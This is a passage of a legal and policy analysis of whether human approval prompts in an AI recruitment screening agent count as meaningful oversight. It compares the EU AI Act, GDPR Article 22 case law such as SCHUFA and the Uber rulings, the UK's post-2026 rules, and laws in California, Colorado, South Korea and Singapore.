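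The Act doesn't stop one person from being both user and overseer. The firm could let only assigned overseers log in, or route every proposed rejection to them, but routing works only if the provider has built it into the host. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that providers can design a system that permits oversight, while deployers control who reviews the decisions, how long reviewers have and how their productivity is measured. It advises buyers to check whether they can build a proper oversight process around a tool. A host that can prompt only the person using it would not suit a firm whose overseer works in another office.

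Users and overseers also need different knowledge. Cabral (2025), a legal scholar, reads Article 26(2) as requiring specialised knowledge of the particular system, well beyond what ordinary staff need. *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), from the think tank Interface, divides staff into three tiers and puts everyone who operates or oversees a high-risk system in the top one. Every user of the screening agent would then have an overseer's training, no matter who saw the prompt. This would be expensive for a firm with high staff turnover, and it wouldn't give anyone authority or time.

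### Four people at the same prompt

Suppose the prompt about C-0417 could reach any of four people. On ordinary assumptions about their jobs, they do very differently on the four tests:

| Person | Could recognise a wrong call? | Taught how this agent fails? | May refuse without penalty? | Has time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Yes, with the CV | Only if the firm arranged it | Usually | Not for 200 a day |
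| Temporary worker with a quota | Obvious errors | Unlikely | On paper | No |
| Manager who receives forwarded prompts | Yes, with the CV | Often not | Yes | Rarely |
| Job applicant using the firm's chatbot | Errors about themselves | No | Only for their own application | Yes |

The recruiter is the natural choice of overseer, but the firm still has to assign them. A recruiter who answers prompts only because the agent appeared on their screen isn't an assigned overseer, even if they would be good at it. The firm can fix this cheaply by assigning the recruiter in writing, training them and limiting the number of prompts. Interface suggests documenting both the assignment and an assessment of the person's competence, and reviewing them at least once a year or when the system changes.

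Article 26(2) refers to natural persons, not employees, so a temporary worker could qualify. The bigger obstacle is the minimum quota of 200 prompts in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2 minutes 24 seconds for each. A denial that takes ten minutes to write up uses up the time allotted to four candidates. The worker may deny any call, but denying many would mean missing the quota and losing the job. The EDPS, by contrast, recommends a maximum workload per shift for people who supervise automated decisions.

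The manager has the most authority but often the least information. Suppose the recruiter has doubts about C-0417 and forwards the prompt, and the manager's phone shows only a candidate number and the word "rejected". Forwarding helps if the recruiter attaches the CV and explains the doubt, because a second person with more authority then reviews the case properly.

The EDPS describes two ways for a second person to check a decision. In a sequential check, the manager sees what the recruiter decided and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel check, both decide without knowing the other's answer, which keeps the recruiter's opinion from swaying the manager. Forwarding a prompt to the manager normally creates a sequential check. If the manager replies "fine, go ahead" and the recruiter then clicks "Allow once", the host records the recruiter as the approver.

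In the oddest case, the person who clicks is the job applicant. A chatbot on the firm's careers page runs an agent, which shows applicant C-0417 the prompt "You appear to have less than two years' experience. Withdraw your application?" In the protocol's terms, C-0417 is the user, and the confirmation hook has worked as designed. But the firm hasn't assigned C-0417 to oversee anything, and C-0417 has no authority over how the agent treats other people. C-0417 also wants the job, which isn't the intention that Sterz and colleagues expect of an overseer. Article 26(11) requires the firm to tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

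Still, C-0417 would spot the misread dates faster than anyone at the firm, so the chatbot's question is a useful way to correct the record. The EDPS lists feedback and appeals from affected people as a safeguard alongside review by trained staff, and someone at the firm needs to act on what C-0417 reports.

### Fink's markers of authority, comprehension and environment

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a May 2026 commentary on the AI Act. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, she organises the article's requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the overseer's authority, understanding of the system, and working environment.

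The markers overlap with the requirements of Article 26(2). Comprehension covers competence and training, and environment covers support. But Article 14 binds the provider and Article 26(2) binds the deployer, so either company could be responsible for the same weakness at an approval prompt. If the recruiter doesn't understand a proposed rejection, the firm may have skipped the training, or the provider may have designed a prompt that no training could make intelligible. If the recruiter is afraid to click "Deny", the firm is more likely to be responsible.

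Environment, which includes whether the work keeps people alert, is the easiest marker to overlook because it doesn't appear on the screen. The EDPS borrows an idea from X-ray security screening, where software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught them. The recruitment firm could add a fictitious candidate with an excellent CV and have the agent propose a rejection. Catching the error would sharpen the recruiter's attention, and repeated misses would be a warning that the recruiter no longer passes the competence test. The EDPS adds that such exercises mustn't harm the people affected by the system or the operators' performance, so the firm shouldn't plant errors in real applications.

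In a podcast about her research on public authorities, Fink describes officials who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. She argues that this sets them up for failure. She would define the goal of oversight first and then give people tasks they can do well. Leiden University reports her view that people aren't great at double-checking the accuracy of an algorithm's output, but can provide procedural safeguards such as hearing the person affected. An approval prompt gives people the task of double-checking. On Fink's view, the recruiter might do more good by phoning C-0417 than by responding to the prompt, though a firm with 200 rejections a day won't phone everyone.

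### What the AI literacy duty adds

Article 4 of the Act imposes a broader and weaker duty, which already applies. It covers staff and anyone else who operates or uses AI systems on behalf of a provider or deployer. Until July 2026, providers and deployers had to ensure, to their best extent, that these people had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the new wording, which requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but adds that they don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. AI literacy means the skills, knowledge and understanding needed to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm.

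According to the preamble to the Omnibus, the legislature relaxed the AI literacy rules because strict obligations didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, says on its *AI literacy* page that organisations should still ensure a general understanding of AI and take account of the risks of the specific system, but they need no standard course, certificate or AI officer. The rules also cover contractors, so a firm can't leave out temporary workers.

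Enforcement of Article 4 looks weak. Cabral noted before the amendment that the Act's own list of fines doesn't include breaches of the article, although member states may add penalties. The Bundesnetzagentur still advises organisations to record their measures, because a lack of AI literacy can breach a duty of care, particularly if harm results.

The recruitment firm might satisfy Article 4 with an hour's introduction to language models, because that article requires only an effort. The same hour wouldn't satisfy Article 26(2), which requires that the overseer actually have the necessary competence and training. Handing out the manual may not satisfy even Article 4. A Q&A on the website of AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, warns that relying on the instructions for use might be "ineffective and insufficient" in many cases. That advice predates the amendment, however, and a firm could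 now argue that handing out the manual is at least a measure.

Until December 2027, the Act requires the firm to take some steps to improve the recruiter's understanding of AI, but not to show that the recruiter can oversee this agent.

### When the agent is better at the task than the overseer

The competence test depends on the firm finding someone who can recognise when the agent is wrong, which may stop being possible as agents improve. The EDPS quotes Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which describes as "an impossible task" asking an operator to check that an automatic system is working when the system was installed because it does the job better than the operator.

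A recruiter who overrules a more accurate agent can introduce more mistakes than they correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is right about 98% of applicants and a good recruiter about 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. The agent would be right and the recruiter wrong in 0.98 × 0.10 = 9.8% of cases, and the recruiter would be right and the agent wrong in 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8%. Out of 240 applications, they would disagree about 28, and the recruiter would be right about only four of them. If the recruiter denied the agent's decision each time they disagreed, they would correct about four mistakes and introduce about 24.

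If competence means judging candidates better than the agent does, nobody at the firm is competent to oversee it. Either competence has to mean something else, or the firm can't lawfully use the agent because it is too accurate, which would be a strange result.

One reply to this objection is that a person can oversee the agent without redoing its work. They need to judge whether it is serving the purpose the firm set and staying within its limits, and whether the consequences are acceptable. Bainbridge herself suggested this when she wrote that the operator can only monitor the computer's decisions "at some meta level". Even if a recruiter can't rank engineers as well as the agent does, they can still notice that it is considering applicants' ages or sending rejections for a vacancy the client has withdrawn.

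The reply is convincing but limited, and two features of hiring make the objection less severe than the figures suggest. First, an overseer who is worse at the whole task can be better at part of it. Checking the dates on C-0417's CV takes no talent for predicting who will make a good engineer. Second, it is hard to say what being "right" about 98% of applicants would mean. The EDPS notes that where a task has no clear correct answer, operators need criteria for a good decision, and choosing those criteria is a human job even if the agent then applies them better than anyone. The objection is still a real one, because most of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

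However, the reply does little to support the approval prompt, because purpose, limits and consequences are mostly visible across many calls and each prompt covers only one. Software can enforce some limits without a person, for instance by withholding applicants' ages from the agent. The reply is also hard to reconcile with Article 14(4), under which the overseer must be able to interpret the output and override it in a particular situation. A provider would have to argue that the words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow less review of individual calls when the agent is demonstrably better at them. No authority has accepted or rejected that argument.

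The EDPS warns that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harmful outcomes has a defective design and shouldn't be in production. An agent that is often wrong about candidates therefore needs repair before it needs an overseer, so the firm can't make the prompt effective by choosing a less accurate agent. If the agent is rarely wrong, the overseer has few mistakes to find among many correct calls. Approving calls one at a time makes most sense between those extremes, or where a person can quickly check for the likely mistakes, such as a wrong date on a CV.

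## Meaningful human involvement in European and UK data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018, so C-0417 doesn't have to wait for Article 14. The GDPR protects a rejected job applicant whether or not the screening agent is high-risk. Courts and regulators have also applied data protection law to companies that relied on nominal human approval of software decisions, and these cases are the closest precedents for an approval prompt.

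*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces Article 22 of the GDPR to a French law of January 1978, which stopped courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive turned the idea into a general right, which the GDPR carried forward.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds the controller, the GDPR's term for whoever determines why and how to process personal data. In the example, the controller is the recruitment firm, even though another company wrote the agent.

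Two of the conditions are easily met in C-0417's case. Rejecting an applicant is a decision about a person, and the GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of a significant effect. The dispute will be about "solely". If the word is read literally, the firm could avoid Article 22 by having someone click once, because the process would then include a human step.

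The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the EU's data protection authorities before the GDPR applied, said in guidelines it revised in February 2018 that a controller can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

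That last requirement is the hardest to meet with an approval prompt, because a recruiter who clicks "Allow once" without opening anything else has considered none of the data behind the rejection. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them. Regulators still apply the same idea.

The firm can reject the candidate by solely automated means only if the decision is necessary for a contract between them, EU or national law authorises it, or the candidate has given explicit consent. If the firm relies on contract or consent, it must also let the candidate obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

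Hiring fits these exceptions badly. Consent is doubtful because someone who needs the job can hardly refuse. For the contract exception, the Working Party gives the example of a company that receives tens of thousands of applications and can't practically sift them by hand. A firm with 240 applications would struggle to argue that manual sifting is impractical. The rules are stricter still for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, which CVs often reveal.

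### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the EU considered who makes a decision when one company's software produces a score and another company acts on it.

SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and passes the scores to lenders. A woman identified as OQ asked how it had calculated hers. According to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The German data protection authority declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, and that court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

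SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank was responsible for the decision, according to *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, a summary by the law firm TLT. A company might make a very similar argument about an approval prompt.

The Court looked at what lenders did with the scores, relying on the Wiesbaden court's description that they drew "strongly" on them (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". On those facts, producing the score was itself an automated decision, even though there was a later step at the bank. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so nobody has to invoke it first, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. The firm could therefore be in breach before C-0417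 complains.

By analogy, the agent's proposal to reject C-0417 could be the decision if the recruiter accepts such proposals in almost all cases. But as with the approval rates in Claude Code, frequent agreement may only mean that the agent is usually right. On a broad reading of SCHUFA, even a careful recruiter who usually agrees with the agent would draw strongly on it. On a narrower reading, a recruiter draws strongly on the agent only if their answer depends on its proposal, so one who reads the CV and independently reaches the same result doesn't.

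The narrower reading seems better. On the broader reading, a careful human decision would become automated merely because the agent had improved. But SCHUFA doesn't settle the matter, because the Court relied on a description of lenders for whom a low score practically decided the application. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection for applicants when one company knew how the score arose and another used it. A recruitment firm that uses an agent for its own hiring is responsible for both the agent's output and how it is used, so this concern is weaker.

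### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt more directly with nominal review in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know what data the decisions were based on. According to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, the drivers learned of the deactivation through a notice and lost significant income because of the deactivation.

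Uber argued that its staff had been involved. The court rejected this "human in the loop" defence and found on the facts that the reviews were only symbolic, according to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions.

Accounts of the case conflict. WageIndicator's summary gives the opposite finding as the ruling, that all the deactivations involved meaningful human intervention. This appears to be the conclusion of the lower court, which the drivers were appealing. It is also hard to reconcile with the summary's statement that there were no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team spoke to a blocked driver and used that conversation to decide whether to deactivate the account permanently.

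If Eurofound is right, having a fraud review team didn't help Uber without evidence that the team's reviews could affect the outcome. Similarly, the recruitment firm can show that a recruiter clicked "Allow once" on C-0417's rejection, but it would also need to show that the recruiter might have clicked "Deny".

The court ruled on the same day in a second Uber case and in one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. These two rulings are mainly relevant to access to information. IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*, an event note from the University of Amsterdam, describes the rulings together as recognising drivers' right to their personal data and to meaningful information about the logic of automated systems for matching, fraud detection and pricing.

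### Rulings and fines since 2023

The Court of Justice ruled on automated decisions again in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A controller that makes such decisions must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, Rijo reports. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must put that claim to the competent authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer. This gives the firm another reason to insist that a human rejected C-0417, because the GDPR's specific duty to explain the logic applies to automated decisions.

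The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. The EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The AP also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about these decisions.

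The case began with complaints from 171 drivers in France. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The fine therefore confirms that an Article 22 breach can be very expensive, but it doesn't establish whether Uber would have avoided one by having a person quickly click to approve each decision. A firm whose recruiter approved every rejection can argue that its case is different. It would have more trouble distinguishing its case from the 2023 judgment, where people had at least nominally taken part in the decisions.

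Uber has appealed. According to a news report carried by Euronext, the company denies ever having automated permanent deactivations, so the facts are in dispute too.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several other recent Article 22 disputes. Austria's data protection authority ruled against automated credit scoring indicators in September 2025. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an approval prompt in an AI agent.

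### The Dutch regulator's draft on human intervention

In March 2025, well before the fine, the AP opened a consultation on what makes human intervention in algorithmic decisions meaningful. According to PPC Land, the regulator argued in its draft that human assessors must have real authority to overrule an algorithm's result and must use it when the case warrants.

A "Deny" button alone cannot satisfy the second requirement. Suppose the recruiter is senior, well trained and free to refuse, but approves C-0417's rejection without opening the CV. Because the employment dates were wrong, the recruiter should have used their authority to refuse, but didn't.

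The requirement is better read as a test of the recruiter's general practice. Taken too literally, it would turn every mistake into an automated decision, though even a careful recruiter can misread a CV. If the agent makes obvious mistakes and the recruiter never corrects any, the recruiter's authority is probably only nominal.

### The UK's rules since February 2026

The UK has moved meaningful human involvement from guidance into statute, while making automated decisions easier to justify. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The change isn't retroactive, so the old rule still governs a decision made in January 2026.

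Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22D also lets the government specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement, so ministers could in principle decide whether clicking an approval prompt is enough.

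For now the detail comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), until recently the UK's data protection regulator. Its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), uses ADM for automated decision-making and lists what a person should do or have:

- They assess the decision at a point where they can actually affect the outcome.
- They have the ability to influence the outcome.
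- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have suitable training and understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- They take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The list isn't exhaustive, and the person should apply it to every decision they make about someone. The ICO considers occasional spot checks insufficient, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. It also expects organisations to record how the person was involved.

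In the ICO's example of adequate involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The manager doesn't have to repeat the system's work by monitoring arrivals. For C-0417, the equivalent would be a recruiter who looks at the CV and the agent's reason before deciding, but doesn't necessarily rank all 240 applicants again.

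Someone must also get involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. An approval prompt fits this timing well because the database changes only after the person clicks to approve. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement because it happens long before any decision about a particular person.

This poses a difficulty for "Always allow". A recruiter who grants this standing approval at the third rejection has acted before the agent evaluates the remaining candidates, much as a system designer does. The recruiter has no involvement in the later rejections unless another step brings them back in.

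An agent that reads a CV and judges whether the candidate has suitable experience is evaluating personal information, even if the recruiter wrote "at least two years' experience" in the instructions. The agent got C-0417's dates wrong while making this kind of judgement. The firm might argue that the agent merely applied the recruiter's rule, since the ICO excludes simple rules that a human has already set. But the ICO's example is much simpler than judging a CV: a business decides in advance which payment cards to accept. A form that rejects anyone who ticks "no" beside "Do you have a driving licence?" is probably similar to the ICO's example.

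### What failing the test costs in the UK

In the EU, rejecting a candidate without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. In the UK, the firm usually has to give the candidate information about the decision, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result.

A British firm could therefore stop asking recruiters to click through rejections and focus on reviewing the cases that candidates challenge. That might help C-0417 more than a distracted recruiter would, because C-0417 knows the correct employment dates. It would help less for candidates who don't realise anything went wrong.

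The UK rules remain strict, however, if the decision rests even partly on special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For example, if a CV attributes a two-year gap to illness and the agent takes the illness into account, a rejection could fall under those rules. An organisation also can't rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as its legal basis for automated decisions.

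Many employers may not know that they are making solely automated decisions. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on such decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean*. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

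The guidance could still change. The ICO's *Technology* page, which lists guidance in development, gives winter 2026 for the final version. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (DCMS, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). In a report on online advertising dated 13 November, the Information Commission (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. It also said that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by having an agent do the work.

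The UK ICO has called for evidence from AI agent firms on topics that include logging and who counts as the controller (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The responses will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, so more specific rules for agents may follow.

### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission also wants to loosen the EU rule. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would turn Article 22 of the GDPR into a list of conditions under which a controller may make solely automated decisions. PPC Land reports that the text explicitly allows such decisions even when a human could decide instead. This proposal is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed Article 14 of the AI Act.

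The proposal could help the recruitment firm rely on the contract exception. At present, C-0417 can argue that automation wasn't necessary because a recruiter could have read 240 applications. That argument would be much weaker under the proposal. Whether human involvement was meaningful would still matter, because the conditions would apply only to solely automated decisions.

The EU hadn't adopted the change when PPC Land reported on the Uber fine in late August 2026, and Rijo's explainer of 16 October still describes the existing Article 22 as the law. Until a new text takes effect, the firm has to follow the existing one.

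### Three hundred rejections in an hour

Suppose the firm is filling several posts, and a recruiter approves 300 proposed rejections in an hour, an average of 12 seconds each. The recruiter sees each candidate's number and proposed status but never opens a CV or clicks "Deny".

These rejections are very probably solely automated. The recruiter hasn't considered the relevant data or influenced any result, so the clicks are a token gesture under the Working Party's guidelines. SCHUFA supports the same conclusion, because the agent's proposal determines the outcome every time. In 2019 the ICO similarly advised that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. It said monitoring reports should flag these reviewers (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*,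 2019).

A second recruiter handles 40 proposed rejections in six hours, an average of nine minutes each. This recruiter opens every file, compares it with the job description and reverses three of the agent's proposals. If the recruiter has the authority and training for the job, all 40 are human decisions, including the 37 approvals, because the recruiter considered each candidate and could have decided differently.

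The two recruiters differ in several ways at once. Changing one fact at a time in the second recruiter's day shows which of them matter:

- The recruiter reads all 40 files but reverses nothing. The decisions can still be human, since the agent may have been right 40 times. But the firm has lost its best evidence and needs some other way to show that the recruiter assessed the candidates.
- The recruiter reads every file, but a manager has forbidden reversals. The decisions are then solely automated, however carefully the recruiter reads, because the recruiter can't change anything.
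- The recruiter reads the files in the evening, after the database has already emailed the candidates. This may be a useful safeguard, but it comes too late to be involvement in the original decision.
- The recruiter receives 300 proposals, reads 40 files and approves the other 260 unread. The 40 decisions are human and the 260 probably aren't. If C-0417 is among the 260, the care that the recruiter took over other people doesn't help the firm.
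- The recruiter reverses three proposals at random to meet a quota. The log now contains reversals, but the recruiter still hasn't considered anybody's application. This is close to what the Working Party meant by fabricating human involvement.

The speed of a review is evidence of whether human involvement was meaningful, as it is of automation bias, but it isn't the legal test. Still, 12 seconds seems too short to judge someone's whole career.

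Reversals of an agent's decisions are evidence of meaningful human involvement, but they are not a requirement. If recruiters reverse none of the agent's decisions over thousands of cases, their involvement looks doubtful, particularly if the agent is known to make mistakes. No published guideline sets a minimum reversal rate, and a fixed minimum would encourage recruiters to reverse sound decisions.

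### Whether a human decided, and whether people can oversee the system

Article 22 asks whether a person meaningfully took part in one decision. Article 14 asks whether people can effectively oversee a system. An approval prompt is relevant to both, which makes it tempting to treat them as one test, but they differ in almost every respect:

| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 14 AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did a human meaningfully take part in this decision? | Can people effectively oversee this system? |
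| What matters | What the recruiter did about C-0417 | What the system lets an overseer understand and do |
| Who has the duty | The controller, here the recruitment firm | The provider, here the software company |
| Which systems | Any technology, if the decision is significant | High-risk AI systems |
| When it applies | Since May 2018 | From 2 December 2027 for recruitment agents |
| If the answer is no | The firm needs an exception | The system doesn't meet the Act's design requirements |

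A firm can satisfy Article 22 while the provider fails Article 14. Suppose the host makes the recruiter open C-0417's CV before the buttons become active, and the recruiter spots the misread dates and clicks "Deny". The recruiter reviews every other candidate just as carefully, so a human has decided each case. But the host has no way to stop the agent, shows no results across candidates, and comes with no information about the agent's known problem with reading dates. The recruiter therefore can't monitor the system for anomalies or halt it safely, which Article 14(4) requires the provider to make possible.

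People may be able to oversee an agent effectively even if it never asks for approval. Suppose a recruitment agent rejects candidates without asking anyone, and the host holds the rejection emails until the next morning. A trained overseer sees the full list and the rejection rates for different groups, and can open any file, reverse any result and stop the agent. The provider has a good argument that people can effectively oversee this system, since the AI Act doesn't require anyone to confirm each rejection in recruitment.

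That evening the overseer opens 20 of the 200 files, but not C-0417's, and finds no problems. The overseer could have opened C-0417's file and corrected the mistake, and Article 14 is about this kind of ability. But nobody considered C-0417's application before the email went out, so the rejection is probably still a solely automated decision under Article 22.

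## How laws outside Europe define a real human review

Suppose the firm also recruits in California, Colorado, South Korea and Singapore, using the same agent and the same prompt. In each place, the prompt shows only C-0417's number and the word "rejected", and the recruiter clicks "Allow once" without opening the CV.

California and Colorado specify what a human reviewer must do, and their requirements are similar to the UK regulator's draft list for meaningful human involvement. South Korea requires human supervision of the system, and Singapore advises companies to choose points at which an agent must wait for approval.

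### California

California's rules on automated decisions are regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the rules, says they took effect on 1 January 2026. Under section 7200, businesses that already automate significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions.

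The rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of human involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, "and any other information that is relevant" to making or changing the decision
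- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The reviewer must meet all three conditions. The senior recruiter who clicked without opening the CV fails the second, but probably meets the first and third.

The regulation doesn't name any document the reviewer must open, but the words "any other information" make it hard for the firm to argue that the agent's verdict is sufficient. When the output is a single word, the CV is the obvious document to check it against.

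Failing the test isn't illegal in itself, but it means the agent counts as automated decision-making technology, so the firm has to follow the rules for such technology, including letting people opt out. CompliancePoint's *CCPA ADMT, Cybersecurity Audit, and Risk Assessment Rules Finalized* lists exceptions to the opt-out. One applies if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision, and another covers hiring decisions. Approving an agent's decisions without really reviewing them may therefore have less serious consequences for a recruitment firm than for other businesses.

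The California Privacy Protection Agency originally proposed a wider rule. Its *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially facilitates human decisions, so it would probably have applied to the screening agent even if a recruiter read every CV. Under the final text, the rules don't apply to the agent if a recruiter reads every CV, which gives the firm a strong incentive to claim that its recruiters review CVs carefully.

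### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, but its main duties never took effect. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the state delayed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, and that the governor then signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

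Enforcement may start later than that. After the governor signed the law, the legal news site LawFuel reported that a court had put enforcement on hold until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI can make that request up to 28 days after the state finalises its rules, which the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. Firms could therefore have duties for some time before the state can enforce them.

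Colorado's law still covers an agent when a recruiter reviews its proposals carefully, because it applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), in the version introduced on 1 May, uses this term for output that is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or recommending. A proposal to reject C-0417 is a recommendation, and it would probably count even if the recruiter spent nine minutes on the CV. CFO Dive reports that the law would not cover an agent that only summarised CVs for a human reader, without any score, ranking or recommendation that influenced the outcome.

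The human review comes after the decision. A rejected candidate can ask for "meaningful human review and reconsideration", which the firm must provide to the extent commercially reasonable. The introduced bill defines the reviewer as someone whom the deployer designates, who has authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and who:

- considers relevant, available primary evidence
- has training in conducting the review
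- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors

Holland & Knight (2026) and Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* list essentially the same elements in their summaries of the final law.

The recruiter's click on "Allow once" can't be this review, because it is part of the decision that C-0417 wants reviewed. Suppose C-0417 objects and the host sends a manager a second prompt, "Confirm rejection of C-0417?" A manager who confirms without opening the CV has considered no primary evidence and has defaulted to the agent's output. A manager who hasn't been told that the agent has trouble with dates also lacks information about a material limitation.

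The firm's best defence is the phrase "commercially reasonable". If 20 of 200 rejected candidates asked for a review and each review took nine minutes, the work would take three hours, which is hard to call unreasonable. If all 200 asked, it would take 30 hours, and the firm would have a better case for a shorter process. The firm can rely less on the word "available", because the CV is in its own files.

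The candidate can also correct inaccurate personal data used in the decision. C-0417's CV is accurate, but the agent misread it. If the agent saved "14 months' experience" in the database, C-0417 has a fairly clear case for correction. If the agent never saved the mistake, C-0417 may have no record to correct.

C-0417 can't sue under the new law itself. The attorney general enforces it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) page. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a firm 60 days to fix a violation that appears fixable. The law also requires the agent's developer to provide the firm with instructions for human review, so shipping only a two-line prompt isn't enough.

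### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Its stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, which may significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment as an example. The Act lists the areas covered, and the government can add others by presidential decree, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*.

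Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) summarises the oversight duty as a requirement to have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision. This duty is closer to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act than to the Californian test, because it concerns the system as a whole. As under Article 14, the provider can cite a confirmation hook as part of the mechanism, but approving rejections one at a time hardly amounts to supervising the system.

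Another duty might help C-0417 more. Cooley reports that operators must provide a meaningful explanation of a high-impact system's outcomes, including the key criteria behind them. The prompt leaves out this information, but a provider that has to produce it anyway could show it to the recruiter.

It is less clear whether the recruitment firm has any of these duties. Shin & Kim describe a deployer as someone who provides AI products or services using a developer's AI, which differs from the EU definition. The software company that sells the agent is covered. A manufacturer that uses the agent to hire its own staff probably isn't a deployer, but a recruitment firm that sells AI-assisted screening to clients might be. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* mentions practical guidelines on high-impact AI that a Korean government agency published on the day the Act took effect.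 Those guidelines would be the first place to look for an answer.

### Singapore

Singapore's text deals most directly with agents, but it is only guidance. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January 2026, the day the Korean law took effect. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, developed the framework.

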